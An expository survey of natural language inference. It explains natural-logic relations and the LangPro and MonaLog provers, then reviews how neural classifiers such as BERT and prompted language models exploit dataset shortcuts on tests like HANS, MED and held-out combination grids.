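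Polarity marks explain inferences in which one word is more general than another, but they don't cover words that exclude each other. "Stimpy is a cat" entails "Stimpy is not a poodle", though neither "cat" nor "poodle" is more general than the other.

### Seven relations between words and between sentences

MacCartney and Manning added exclusion. They treat the meaning of a word as a set of things within a universe U, which contains everything under discussion. Two sets x and y divide U into four regions: things in both, in x only, in y only and in neither. Each region is either empty or not, which gives 16 cases. In nine of them, x or y is empty or fills the whole universe. MacCartney and Manning set these aside because people rarely use words that apply to nothing or to everything. The other seven cases are their basic relations:

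| Relation of x to y | Example | Definition | Label, if x and y are sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | couch, sofa | x = y | Entailment |
| Forward entailment | crow, bird | x ⊂ y | Entailment |
| Reverse entailment | European, French | x ⊃ y | Neutral |
| Negation | human, nonhuman | x ∩ y = ∅ and x ∪ y = U | Contradiction |
| Alternation | cat, dog | x ∩ y = ∅ and x ∪ y ≠ U | Contradiction |
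| Cover | animal, nonhuman | x ∩ y ≠ ∅ and x ∪ y = U | Neutral |
| Independence | hungry, hippo | all other cases | Neutral |

The definitions also work for sentences if x and y are the sets of possible worlds in which the sentences are true. Two sentences in alternation, for example, are never true together but can both be false. Cover, the least familiar relation, means that at least one of the two always holds, just as everything is either an animal or nonhuman. It rarely describes a premise and hypothesis directly, but it comes up in intermediate steps of calculations.

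Each edit to a sentence produces one of these relations. Replacing a word produces the relation between the old word and the new one, which a system can often look up in WordNet. Deleting a modifier normally produces forward entailment ("red car" to "car"), and inserting one produces reverse entailment. Some words need their own entries. Inserting or deleting "not" produces negation, and deleting "former" from "former student" produces alternation. Deleting "managed to" from "he managed to escape" produces equivalence, while deleting "refused to" from "he refused to fight" produces alternation, because a person who refused to fight did not fight.

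### Projecting a relation through its context

The relation between two words can differ from the relation between the sentences that contain them. "Early" and "late" exclude each other, and so do "Everyone was early" and "Everyone was late", but "Someone was early" and "Someone was late" can both be true. MacCartney and Manning therefore give each context a table that converts the relation between the words into the relation between the larger phrases. This method, which they call projection, extends the upward and downward marks to all seven relations.

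| Relation between the words | After "not" | Noun of "every" | Verb phrase of "every" | Noun or verb phrase of "some" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward entailment | Reverse | Reverse | Forward | Forward |
| Reverse entailment | Forward | Forward | Reverse | Reverse |
| Negation | Negation | Alternation | Alternation | Cover |
| Alternation | Cover | Independence | Alternation | Independence |
| Cover | Alternation | Alternation | Independence | Cover |

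Equivalence and independence pass through all these contexts unchanged. The first two rows restate the upward and downward marks. The other rows are new, and several assume that the sets involved are neither empty nor universal.

### Joining the relations of successive edits

Going from premise to hypothesis usually takes several edits, and the system has to combine the relations they produce. If the relation of x to y and the relation of y to z are known, the relation of x to z sometimes follows. "Fish" and "human" are in alternation, and "human" and "nonhuman" are in negation, so "fish" must forward-entail "nonhuman". MacCartney and Manning call this operation a join. The table below gives the joins of five of the relations, with the first relation on the left and the second at the top. A question mark means the result is not determined.

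| | Forward | Reverse | Negation | Alternation | Cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Forward** | Forward | ? | Alternation | Alternation | ? |
| **Reverse** | ? | Reverse | Cover | ? | Cover |
| **Negation** | Cover | Alternation | Equivalence | Reverse | Forward |
| **Alternation** | ? | Alternation | Forward | ? | Forward |
| **Cover** | Cover | ? | Reverse | Reverse | ? |

Joining any relation with equivalence leaves it unchanged. Joining alternation with alternation gives a question mark, because two alternations do not determine the relation between the first word and the last. For example, "dog" excludes "cat", and "cat" excludes both "poodle" and "horse", but "dog" includes "poodle" and excludes "horse".

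The full table has 49 joins, and 17 of them are undetermined. Independence is always a possible result in these cases, so MacCartney and Manning's program, NatLog, records independence.

### Three edits that work and three that do not

The Stimpy inference takes three edits:

| Sentence after the edit | Edit | Relation between the words | After projection | Joined with earlier edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
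| Stimpy is a dog | cat → dog | Alternation | Alternation | Alternation |
| Stimpy is not a dog | insert "not" | Negation | Negation | Forward entailment |
| Stimpy is not a poodle | dog → poodle | Reverse entailment | Forward entailment | Forward entailment |

In the last row, "dog" is more general than "poodle", but it comes after "not", so projection turns reverse entailment into forward entailment. The final relation is forward entailment, so the label is entailment.

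The same procedure finds contradictions. To get from "We were not permitted to smoke" to "We smoked Cuban cigars", NatLog deletes "permitted to", deletes "not" and inserts "Cuban cigars". The projected relations are forward entailment, negation and reverse entailment. The first two join to alternation, and alternation joined with reverse entailment is still alternation, so the sentences contradict each other.

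Now take "Not all birds fly" and "Some birds do not fly". They mean the same thing, so the label should be entailment. The edits go as follows:

1. Deleting "not" gives "All birds fly". The relation is negation.
2. Replacing "all" with "some" gives "Some birds fly". The relation is forward entailment, and negation joined with forward entailment is cover.
3. Inserting "not" before "fly" gives "Some birds do not fly". The relation between the verb phrases is negation, which "some" projects as cover. Cover joined with cover is undetermined.

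NatLog would record independence and answer "neutral". Changing the order of the three edits doesn't help, because all six orders lead to an undetermined join. Each step is correct, but a join keeps only the relation between two sentences and drops the details of how they are related. MacCartney and Manning acknowledge that their method misses such equivalences between "not all" and "some not", which first-order logic proves in a few lines.

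Long chains of edits lose information in the same way. MacCartney and Manning found by simulation that joining randomly chosen relations leads to a result with no information after only five joins on average. Real edits lose information more slowly because many of them produce equivalence or forward entailment. The method also has no general way to combine several premises, and it mishandles presuppositions. "He didn't admit that he knew" implies that he did know, so it contradicts "He didn't know", but the method treats the two as neutral.

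The theory does not supply the sequence of edits or every relation between words. NatLog takes the edits from another source and uses machine learning to predict the relations that its lexical resources don't settle. On the single-premise problems in FraCaS, which make up a little over half of the set, its accuracy was 70% and its precision 89%. It got all but one of the quantifier problems right. On the longer and more varied texts of the third RTE challenge, which used two labels, its accuracy was only 59%.

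### LangPro: a failed search for a counterexample

LangPro keeps the logical forms of natural logic but replaces the chain of edits with a proof. Abzianidze (2015), in *A Tableau Prover for Natural Logic and Language*, built it on a theory by Reinhard Muskens. Its logical forms stay close to the wording of the sentence. For example, "Not all birds fly" becomes *not all bird fly*, and only the grouping of the words and their types are added. The prover assumes that the premise is true and the hypothesis false, then works out what else would have to be true. If every possibility ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists and the premise entails the hypothesis. Logicians call this kind of proof a tableau. For the pair that defeated the edits, it runs as follows:

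1. Assume that "not all birds fly" is true and "some bird does not fly" is false.
2. By the first assumption, "all birds fly" is false. So there is something, *c*, that is a bird and does not fly.
3. By the second assumption, nothing is a bird that does not fly. So either *c* is not a bird, or *c* flies. The proof splits into two branches.
4. The first branch says that *c* is a bird and is not a bird. The second says that *c* flies and does not fly. Both are impossible, so both branches close.

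The proof succeeds because it tracks an individual bird, which the seven relations cannot do. The method also handles several premises, since they can all go into the starting assumptions. For example, LangPro proves that "Several pugs bark" and "Every dog which barks is vicious" together contradict "No pug is evil", using the facts that pugs are dogs and that whatever is vicious is evil.

LangPro runs two tableaux for each problem, one that tests for entailment by assuming the hypothesis is false and one that tests for contradiction by assuming it is true. If exactly one closes, LangPro returns the corresponding label. Otherwise it returns "neutral".

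The rules can also use monotonicity directly. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (Abzianidze, 2023) shows how LangPro proves that "Many birds hover high" contradicts "Few birds fly" without defining "many" or "few" in first-order logic. The proof has two branches, and both end in contradiction. In one, something hovers without flying, although hovering is a kind of flying. In the other, "many" and "few" hold of the same birds and the same activity.

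The LangPro prover (Abzianidze, 2017) has about 80 rules. About a quarter come from Muskens, and Abzianidze wrote the others while working through development problems. A separate list gives the monotonicity and similar properties of about 20 words, most of them quantifiers. Facts about other words come from WordNet. LangPro doesn't choose between a word's senses, so it accepts a link if any sense of one word falls under any sense of another. Abzianidze also added a few missing links by hand, such as that a note is a kind of paper.

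### MonaLog: generating sentences until one matches

Hu and colleagues built MonaLog to find out how well the simplest possible system could perform. It marks the polarity of each word in the premise and generates new sentences from it. In upward positions it substitutes more general words or deletes modifiers, and in downward positions it does the opposite. From "Every linguist swims" it can produce "Most linguists swim", "Every semanticist swims" and "Every linguist moves", which it adds to a set of entailed sentences.

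MonaLog generates a second set, of contradictions, by swapping "some" and "no" at the start of a sentence, swapping the object's quantifier with "no", or adding or removing a negation on the main verb. It then looks for the hypothesis in the two sets. If the hypothesis is in neither, MonaLog repeats the process on the generated sentences, up to two replacements deep, and answers "neutral" if it still finds no match. One replacement turns "A schoolgirl with a black bag is on a crowded train" into "A girl with a black bag is on a crowded train".

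MonaLog uses a WordNet relation only if both words occur in the sentence pair. This keeps the search small but does not rule out the wrong sense of a word. For example, MonaLog and LangPro both infer that a man who is crying is screaming, but SICK labels the pair neutral.

MonaLog compares strings, so it needs the two sentences to have nearly the same structure. It ignores small differences such as "a" and "-ing", and before the search it turns passive sentences into active ones and "There is no man doing something" into "No man is doing something". These and similar conversions added about 2.5 points of accuracy on the corrected SICK labels. MonaLog still misses other rewordings. For example, it has no rule that turns "fishing poles" into "tools used for fishing". Chen and colleagues later used a neural network in NeuralLog to handle such rewordings.

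Hu and colleagues planned to train BERT on sentences generated by MonaLog, so they checked 100 of them by hand. All 100 had the right label, but ten were unnatural, usually because a phrase appeared twice. An earlier system by Hu, Chen and Moss (2019) used the same polarity marks and solved every monotonicity problem in FraCaS, including those with several premises.

### What the systems score on SICK

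The table gives the results Chen and colleagues list for the SICK test set with its original labels. BERT is the only system here that learned from SICK's training pairs.

| System | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangPro | 98.0% | 58.1% | 81.4% |
| ccg2lambda with added axioms | 97.0% | 63.6% | 83.1% |
| MonaLog | 83.8% | 70.7% | 77.2% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 86.8% | 85.4% | 86.7% |

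The recall for ccg2lambda is 1.5 points above the 62.1% given earlier for the same method, a difference that doesn't affect the comparison. MonaLog's precision and recall are averages over all three labels, but Hu and colleagues also publish its results for each label. Combining these with the share of each label in SICK (29% entailment, 15% contradiction) gives MonaLog a precision of about 89% and a recall of about 55% on entailment and contradiction together. Measured the same way as the provers, it finds slightly fewer inferences than LangPro and makes more mistakes.

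Most of MonaLog's mistakes involve contradictions. It is right in 97.8% of its entailment verdicts but only 80.1% of its contradiction verdicts. Many of these errors arise because SICK does not make clear whether two sentences refer to the same person or event. MonaLog treats "man" and "woman" as opposites, and 19 of its errors involve this pair. SICK labels "A man is cutting a fish" and "A woman is slicing a fish" as neutral, but "A man is dancing" and "A woman is dancing" as a contradiction. On the corrected labels, 95.0% of MonaLog's contradiction verdicts are right.

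LangPro and ccg2lambda have high precision because almost any fault, such as a wrong parse, a missing fact or a timeout, stops the proof, and they then default to "neutral". They produce a false proof only when a fault happens to let the proof finish.

LangPro does occasionally produce false proofs. Both of its parsers misread "There is no man and child kayaking through gentle waters" as saying that there is no man, which contradicts a sentence about a man in a kayak. In another pair, LangPro proved that playing with a toad entails playing with a frog, because the two words share a sense in WordNet. At 98% precision, it made only about 25 wrong positive verdicts on the 4,927 test pairs. Some of those are probably due to errors in SICK's labels, to which Abzianidze attributes many of the false proofs.

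The need for a complete proof also explains the low recall, because one missing link between the two sentences stops the proof. Martínez-Gómez and colleagues count about 3.6 words in the average SICK hypothesis that do not occur in its premise. If a system could link each of these words to the premise seven times out of eight, and the chances were independent, it would complete only 0.875^3.6, or about 62%, of the proofs. The seven-in-eight figure is invented, and real entailments probably have fewer new words than the average pair, but the calculation shows how a system with good coverage of single words can still miss about four proofs in ten.

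Abzianidze's experiments give some idea of which links are missing. Allowing 800 rule applications per proof instead of 50 raised LangPro's recall only from 57.0% to 58.1%, so the limit on rule applications explains very little. Parsing matters more. Recall was 52.7% with one parser and 54.7% with another, but accepting a proof from either raised it to 58.1%, while precision stayed at 98%. Wrong parses had blocked the extra proofs. For example, one parser took "white dancing" as a noun phrase in "There is no girl in white dancing", so the prover missed the contradiction with "A girl in white is dancing".

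Much of the rest is knowledge that no word list contains. LangPro cannot infer "A man is walking in the rain" from "It is raining on a walking man", because WordNet has no entry linking the two descriptions.

BERT gives every pair the label it scores highest instead of defaulting to "neutral" when it lacks a fact, so its precision and recall are almost equal. It also misses inferences that a prover finds easily. In the 2014 competition for which SICK was made, before BERT existed, the seven best systems all failed on the pair "The man isn't lifting weights" and "The man is lifting barbells". LangPro proved the contradiction from one WordNet fact, that barbells are weights.

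The provers' accuracy is not far below human accuracy, which Abzianidze puts at around 84% on SICK. Always answering "neutral" would score 56%. Later versions gave up some precision for recall. In *Learning as Abduction* (2020), Abzianidze made LangPro learn missing word relations from training data, which raised recall to 67.9% and accuracy to 84.4% but lowered precision to 94.3%.

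## Neural classifiers and the shortcuts they learn

BERT finds far more of SICK's inferences than LangPro does because it doesn't have to prove them. It learns from labelled pairs how to score each label, and it picks the label with the highest score. None of its steps has to correspond to a rule of inference.

### How a transformer labels a pair

BERT is a transformer, a network that represents each word of a text as a long list of numbers, called a vector, and keeps updating each vector with information from the others. Its developers first trained it on Wikipedia and a large collection of books, where it learned to fill in missing words and to tell whether one sentence came after another. Researchers then fine-tune it on inference pairs, such as the 392,702 in MultiNLI's training set. For each pair, the network does the following:

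1. It joins the premise and hypothesis into one sequence, with a marker at the start and another between the two sentences.
2. It looks up a starting vector for every word and marker.
3. It passes the vectors through a stack of layers (12 in the smaller version of BERT). In each layer, every word takes in information from the words in either sentence that match it best. This operation is attention.
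4. It multiplies the final vector of the start marker by a table of learned weights, which gives three scores.
5. It converts the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax.

The classifier in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) uses Llama 2, a language model that reads from left to right, so it takes its scores from the last position in the sequence instead of the first.

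Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. Attention also uses softmax. Suppose the premise is "Two dogs are chasing a cat" and the hypothesis is "Some animals are moving". In one layer, "animals" might have a matching score of 3 with "dogs", 2 with "cat" and 0 with "chasing". Ignoring the other words, softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. The network uses these weights to average the information from the three words and adds the result to the vector for "animals", which now carries information about the dogs and the cat. After several layers, the start marker's vector can reflect how well the whole hypothesis fits the premise.

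The last two steps might then give these (invented) numbers:

| Label | Score | e to the power of the score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.786 |
| Neutral | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.175 |
| Contradiction | −1.0 | 0.37 | 0.039 |

During training, the cross-entropy loss measures how wrong the answer is. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the gold label. The loss is −ln 0.786, or about 0.24, if the gold label is entailment, and −ln 0.175, or about 1.74, if it is neutral. The training program then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If the gold label is neutral, this raises the neutral score and lowers the other two, mainly the entailment score.

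This method can handle rewordings that stop a prover. Words and phrases that occur in similar contexts, such as "fishing poles" and "tools used for fishing", tend to get similar vectors, so nobody has to write a rule that connects them. A weak link between two words lowers the score only a little, but a prover can't complete a proof if it lacks a necessary axiom. Kalouli and colleagues therefore consider neural models well suited to pairs that depend on word similarity and world knowledge, such as "The dog is walking" and "The animal is moving". They expect these models to have trouble with negation, quantifiers and verbs such as "fake", as in "The boy faked the illness" and "The boy was sick".

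The loss depends only on the final probabilities, so a classifier can lower it by using any cue that predicts the label, even one unrelated to inference. Researchers call these unrelated cues shortcuts.

### Guessing the label from the hypothesis alone

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier, fastText, on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise, a system cannot judge whether the hypothesis follows from it. The classifier used only single words and pairs of neighbouring words, yet it labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. On MultiNLI it scored 53.9% on familiar genres and 52.3% on new ones, compared with about 35% for the same baseline.

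The cues come from the way crowdworkers wrote the sentences:

- **Entailment:** workers replaced specific words with general ones, so "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" are common. The hypotheses are also short.
- **Neutral:** workers added plausible details, such as "tall", "sad" or a reason introduced by "because". Half of all SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 words are neutral.
- **Contradiction:** workers used "nobody", "no" and "never", or an activity such as "sleeping" that rules out most others.

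SNLI's instructions may have encouraged some of this. They showed workers a sample premise about two dogs running through a field, with "There are animals outdoors" as its entailment. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) finds that the strongest cues for contradiction in SNLI are still "not", "nobody", "no" and "never".

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test on ten data sets with a neural model that was given only the hypothesis. On six of them, the model did better than always guessing the most common label. Its accuracy was 69.0% on SNLI, but on SICK it predicted "neutral" every time and did no better than that baseline. One likely reason is that SNLI's workers wrote each hypothesis to fit a label, while SICK's workers only labelled finished pairs.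 This doesn't explain every result, because the model also did well on some data sets that workers had not written. On one of these it reached 86.6%, above the best published score for a system that used both sentences.

To find out how much full models depended on such cues, Gururangan's team split the test sets into easy pairs, which fastText had labelled correctly, and hard pairs, which it had not. DIIN, the best of the three neural models they tested, scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy pairs and 72.7% on its hard ones. On the MultiNLI genres seen in training, it scored 87.6% and 64.1%. Its overall scores, 86.5% and 77.0%, therefore overstate its ability to compare two sentences. But fastText got every hard pair wrong by definition, so DIIN must be using the premise as well to get 73% of SNLI's hard pairs right.

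Deleting the easy pairs from the training data would not solve the problem. Removing every contradiction that contains "no", for example, would make the word a cue for the other two labels. Replacing the crowdworkers with language models does not solve it either, since *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypotheses written by the models also contain cues to their labels. Classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses did much better on those of other language models than on SNLI, so the models' hypotheses probably share some of these cues.

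### Changing a single word

Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, took premises from SNLI's training set and changed one word or short phrase in each. "The man is holding a saxophone", for example, became "The man is holding an electric guitar". Crowdworkers checked the results, which left 8,193 pairs. Every new word also occurs somewhere in SNLI's training data. The table gives accuracy as a percentage for systems trained on SNLI:

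| System | SNLI test set | New test set |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention (ignores word order) | 84.7 | 51.9 |
| Residual-Stacked-Encoder (encodes each sentence separately) | 86.0 | 62.2 |
| ESIM (reads words in order and aligns the sentences) | 87.9 | 65.6 |
| KIM (ESIM with WordNet relations added) | 88.6 | 83.5 |
| WordNet lookup, no training | – | 85.8 |
| People (estimate) | 87.7 | 94.1 |

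The new pairs were easier for people but harder for the neural models. ESIM's accuracy depended on how often the two words had occurred in a training contradiction, one in the premise and the other in the hypothesis. It got 40.2% of the pairs right when there were no such examples, 70.6% when there were one to four, and 98.5% when there were a hundred or more. It therefore did well on colours (96.1%), which are common in photo captions, and badly on planets (3.3%).

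The similarity between word vectors that helps with paraphrase also explains part of the failure. "Mexico" and "Peru" occur in similar contexts, so their vectors are close, even though being in Mexico contradicts being in Peru. Decomposable Attention, which does not change its word vectors during training, got 46.2% of contradictions right when the contrasting words had moderately similar vectors, but only 20.2% when the vectors were nearly identical.

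Contradictions make up 7,164 of the test's pairs, so always answering "contradiction" would score 87%, slightly more than the WordNet lookup. The lookup also treats words with a shared parent in WordNet as mutually exclusive, which suits pairs chosen for that property but would fail on many others. Glockner and colleagues recommend the set only as a supplement to ordinary tests. The results show that the tested models lacked particular facts about words, but none of those models is a pretrained transformer like BERT.

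### HANS: three rules that usually work

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested BERT on sentence structure. They suspected that models trained on MultiNLI follow three simple rules:

- **Lexical overlap:** the premise entails any sentence made from its words.
- **Subsequence:** the premise entails any unbroken run of its words.
- **Constituent:** the premise entails any complete phrase or clause in its parse tree.

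Each rule often gives the right answer, and MultiNLI's training set contains far more pairs that support it than pairs that contradict it:

| Rule | Correct | Wrong | Pairs for / against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | "The lawyer was advised by the actor" → "The actor advised the lawyer" | "The doctor was paid by the actor" → "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 / 261 |
| Subsequence | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" → "Tourists helped the lawyer" | "The doctor near the actor danced" → "The actor danced" | 1,274 / 72 |
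| Constituent | "The lawyer knew that the judges shouted" → "The judges shouted" | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" → "The artist slept" | 1,004 / 58 |

Even the 261 exceptions to the first rule may not stop a model from learning it. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could keep the rule and learn a second one about negation.

HANS contains 30,000 pairs built from templates, 10,000 for each rule. Each rule gives the right answer on half of its pairs and the wrong answer on the rest. HANS combines neutral and contradiction into one "non-entailment" label, which leaves two labels, so guessing scores 50%.

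McCoy and colleagues tested Decomposable Attention, ESIM, SPINN (which follows the parse tree) and BERT. All four did well on MultiNLI, where BERT reached 84%. On HANS they nearly always answered "entailment", so their accuracy was almost perfect where the rules work and mostly below 10% where the rules fail. BERT got 39% right on pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

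People found HANS harder than MultiNLI, but they did not make the same errors as the neural classifiers. Crowdworkers averaged 76% accuracy and three linguists averaged 97%. The crowdworkers were about equally accurate on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%), which would not happen if they followed the three rules.

BERT can probably represent the difference between subject and object, since it does well on other tests that require it, such as subject-verb agreement. McCoy and colleagues conclude that MultiNLI did too little to train it to use this information for inference. SPINN's better results on the subsequence and constituent pairs suggest that architecture also matters.

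Later experiments have reproduced BERT's result on HANS. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT with ordinary training correctly classified 9.5% of non-entailments for lexical overlap, 1.4% for subsequences and 5.3% for constituents. It scored 52.4% overall, barely better than guessing.

### MED: upward and downward inferences

Monotonicity gives a similar test, because the same edit can be valid in one position and invalid in another. Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues built MED for this purpose in *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?* (2019). They underlined a phrase in a sentence and asked crowdworkers to make it more specific. They labelled each resulting pair of sentences using polarity rules and kept it only if three more workers all agreed with the label, which left 3,354 of 15,339 pairs. They also reversed many of these pairs and added problems from linguistics publications and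 older test sets, for a total of 5,382.

In a typical downward pair, "Tom hardly ever listens to music" entails "Tom hardly ever listens to rock 'n' roll". BERT trained on MultiNLI got 82.7% of the upward pairs right but only 22.8% of the downward ones. With two labels, 22.8% is much worse than guessing, so BERT was mostly applying the upward pattern to downward positions.

The MultiNLI training set contains only 77 downward inferences, so BERT had little chance to learn how they differ from upward ones. It had particular trouble with "few", which is downward, while "a few" is upward. BERT gave the same answers when the researchers swapped the two.

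Hand-written rules identify monotonicity direction well. The rule-based tagger in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) agrees with MED about the direction of the edited position in 88.3% of pairs, although its developers revised it twice against MED. To decide entailment, a system must also know which phrase is more general. NeuralLog, which combines polarity marks with a neural network, reaches 93.4% on the whole inference task.

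### Repairing a model with more training data

If the training data is the cause, better data should help. In *HELP*, Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019) automatically generated 36,000 more training pairs. They replaced words in parsed sentences with more general or more specific ones from WordNet, or dropped a modifier, and labeled each pair according to the polarity of the changed position. Of 500 pairs they checked by hand, 146 were unnatural, but they kept such pairs.

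| BERT's training data | Upward | Downward | All of MED |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 82.7% | 22.8% | 44.7% |
| MultiNLI and HELP | 76.0% | 70.3% | 71.6% |

The architecture can evidently learn downward inferences, and the cost on MultiNLI itself was tiny, from 84.6% to 84.4%. Whether BERT had learned monotonicity is less clear. The averages hide large losses on some kinds of pair:

| Kind of pair | Example of an entailment | Before HELP | After HELP |
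|---|---|---|---|
| Upward, with "or" | "Every man sang" → "Every man sang or danced" | 4.2% | 32.3% |
| Upward, after two reversals | "Every guest who is not an old friend left" → "Every guest who is not a friend left" | 74.2% | 28.7% |
| Downward, with "or" | "Not many campers have had a sunburn or caught a cold" → "Not many campers have caught a cold" | 80.4% | 40.6% |

Most of the "before" column can be explained if BERT assumed that a longer sentence entails a shorter one. That rule would work on ordinary upward pairs and fail on ordinary downward ones. "Or" makes a phrase longer but more general, so the rule would fail on upward pairs with "or" and work on downward ones, which matches BERT's scores of 4.2% and 80.4%. After training on HELP, BERT seems to have reversed the rule for many sentences with a negative word, which helps when polarity is reversed once and hurts when it is reversed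 twice. A model that worked out polarity from sentence structure would have improved on all three kinds.

Another experiment supports this reading. When Yanaka and colleagues trained BERT only on upward examples, it improved on upward pairs and got worse on downward ones. Training on downward examples had the opposite effect. HELP also contains about 21,000 downward pairs that add or remove words instead of replacing them, but the models failed on many such problems in other test sets.

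Some of the difficulty with other test sets is unrelated to monotonicity. BERT trained on MultiNLI scored 55.4% on SICK, about the same as always answering "neutral". Adding HELP to the training data raised this only to 60.0%, far below the score of BERT trained on SICK. SICK's inconsistent labels probably account for some of this gap.

McCoy and colleagues tried the same kind of repair for HANS. They added 30,000 pairs to the MultiNLI training data, using the same thirty types as HANS but different sentences. BERT then did very well on HANS, and its accuracy on MultiNLI rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%. Since BERT might only have memorised the templates, they repeated the experiment with some types left out of training.

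BERT did well on unseen types that begin with an adverb such as "certainly" or "probably". But it got 0% on passive sentences that entail the hypothesis, probably because the added data contained many passives that don't entail it. BERT also improved on another team's test of comparatives, by a lot on short sentences and a little on long ones.

Kalouli and colleagues conclude from these results that the added types did not help with the missing ones, a somewhat stronger claim than McCoy and colleagues make. They also cite a 2018 study by Yixin Nie, Yicheng Wang and Mohit Bansal, in which training on one type of hard case did not help with other types and could lower overall performance. Kalouli and colleagues argue that language has endlessly many constructions, and that good training data is expensive even for one of them. Added data can fix a known weakness, but a good score on that weakness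 afterwards is little evidence that the model will handle other hard cases.

Some researchers change the training method instead of the data. In a product of experts, the main model trains together with a weaker model that picks up the shortcuts. The method multiplies the two models' probabilities, so the main model learns little from pairs that the shortcuts already solve. The best version in *UNMASK* raised BERT's overall score on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0%, but it got only 19.3% of the subsequence non-entailments and 34.7% of the constituent non-entailments right, which is worse than guessing.

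### Newer models on the same tests

The neural classifiers scored so far all use designs from 2019 or earlier. Language models that answer a written prompt, without fine-tuning on the task, do much better on HANS. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested several of them. The table compares three with the BERT results from *UNMASK*, on the HANS pairs where the rules give the wrong answer:

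| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 9.5% | 1.4% | 5.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 42.2% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemini Pro | 97.7% | 48.6% | 47.2% |
| GPT-4 | 100.0% | 73.5% | 80.0% |

Gemini Pro's errors resemble BERT's. In one case, it inferred from the premise that the manager near the professor recommended the bankers that the professor had recommended them, and its chain-of-thought output described the two statements as syntactically identical. Chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-4's score to 94.0% on the constituent pairs but lowered it to 61.3% on the subsequence pairs.

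Yuan and colleagues also added an irrelevant true statement, such as "and green is not red", to the end of MultiNLI hypotheses. This does not change the correct label, but GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. They attribute the drop to the negation word, which is a cue for contradiction in the training data of many models. When the premise does not mention colours, "neutral" is an understandable answer, which may explain some of the drop.

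Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, report that GPT-4o scored 91% on MultiNLI and 82% on HANS, while their fine-tuned BERT scored 84% and 52%. GPT-4o's HANS score is between those of McCoy's crowdworkers (76%) and linguists (97%), although both groups saw only part of the set.

Their main experiment shows that a higher score on HANS does not always mean better inference. Adding an Abstract Meaning Representation, a graph of the sentence's meaning, to each prompt raised GPT-4o's score on HANS to 87% but lowered its score on MultiNLI to 75%. The graphs exaggerated small differences in wording, so GPT-4o answered "non-entailment" more often, which is the right answer for the difficult pairs in HANS.

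Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o, and some recent conclusions are based on older models. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) concludes that language models are still far from human performance on inference across different subjects, but the prompted models it discusses are Llama 2 and Mistral, both from 2023. MED scores for models from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. HANS has been public since 2019, so its sentences, or descriptions of its three rules, may be in newer models' training data.

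## Tests of whether neural models recombine what they have learned

After extra training on monotonicity or HANS-style pairs, BERT improved on some kinds of sentence and got worse on others. The reason is hard to determine because nobody knows exactly which patterns a training corpus as mixed as MultiNLI contains. Researchers therefore generate training data from a small grammar when they want to test whether a network has learned a rule. They then know every combination of words and structures in the data and can test the network on the combinations they left out.

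### Holding out combinations

A test of this kind has four steps:

1. List the parts, such as quantifiers and types of edit.
2. Train the network on data that contain every part but only some of the combinations.
3. Test it on the remaining combinations.
4. Compare its score with a control. This can be the same kind of network trained on all the combinations, or the same network tested on new sentences that contain only familiar combinations.

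Without a control, a low score could mean that the network can't do the task at all. An ordinary test set, drawn the same way as the training data, can't replace held-out combinations because it mostly repeats familiar ones. In *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) tested transformers on a puzzle about rearranging a grid of digits. Their best transformer solved 79.6% of an ordinary test set but only 55.3% of a set built around moves that interact.

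Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Models Learn Systematicity of Monotonicity Inference in Natural Language?*, applied the design to inference. This small version of their grid shows which combinations go into training and which into the test:

| Quantifier | "dogs" → "animals" | "small dogs" → "dogs" | "dogs in the park" → "dogs" |
|---|---|---|---|
| some (upward) | train | train | train |
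| a few (upward) | train | test | test |
| no (downward) | train | test | test |

The top row shows that dropping an adjective makes a phrase more general, just as replacing "dogs" with "animals" does. The first column shows that "no" reverses the direction of inference and "a few" doesn't. Together they determine the answer in every cell marked "test". For example, "No dogs ran" must entail "No small dogs ran". The real experiment had eight quantifiers and seven types of edit, for 56 combinations. In the hardest version, the training data covered 14 of them and the test the other 42.

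Atticus Geiger, Ignacio Cases, Lauri Karttunen and Christopher Potts argued in 2019 that a test is fair only if the training data determine the right answers. If "few" never occurs in training, no learner can tell that it is downward, so a failure on "few" does not show whether the network can recombine what it has learned. The grid above is fair because every quantifier and every edit appears in training at least once in a combination that reveals how it behaves.

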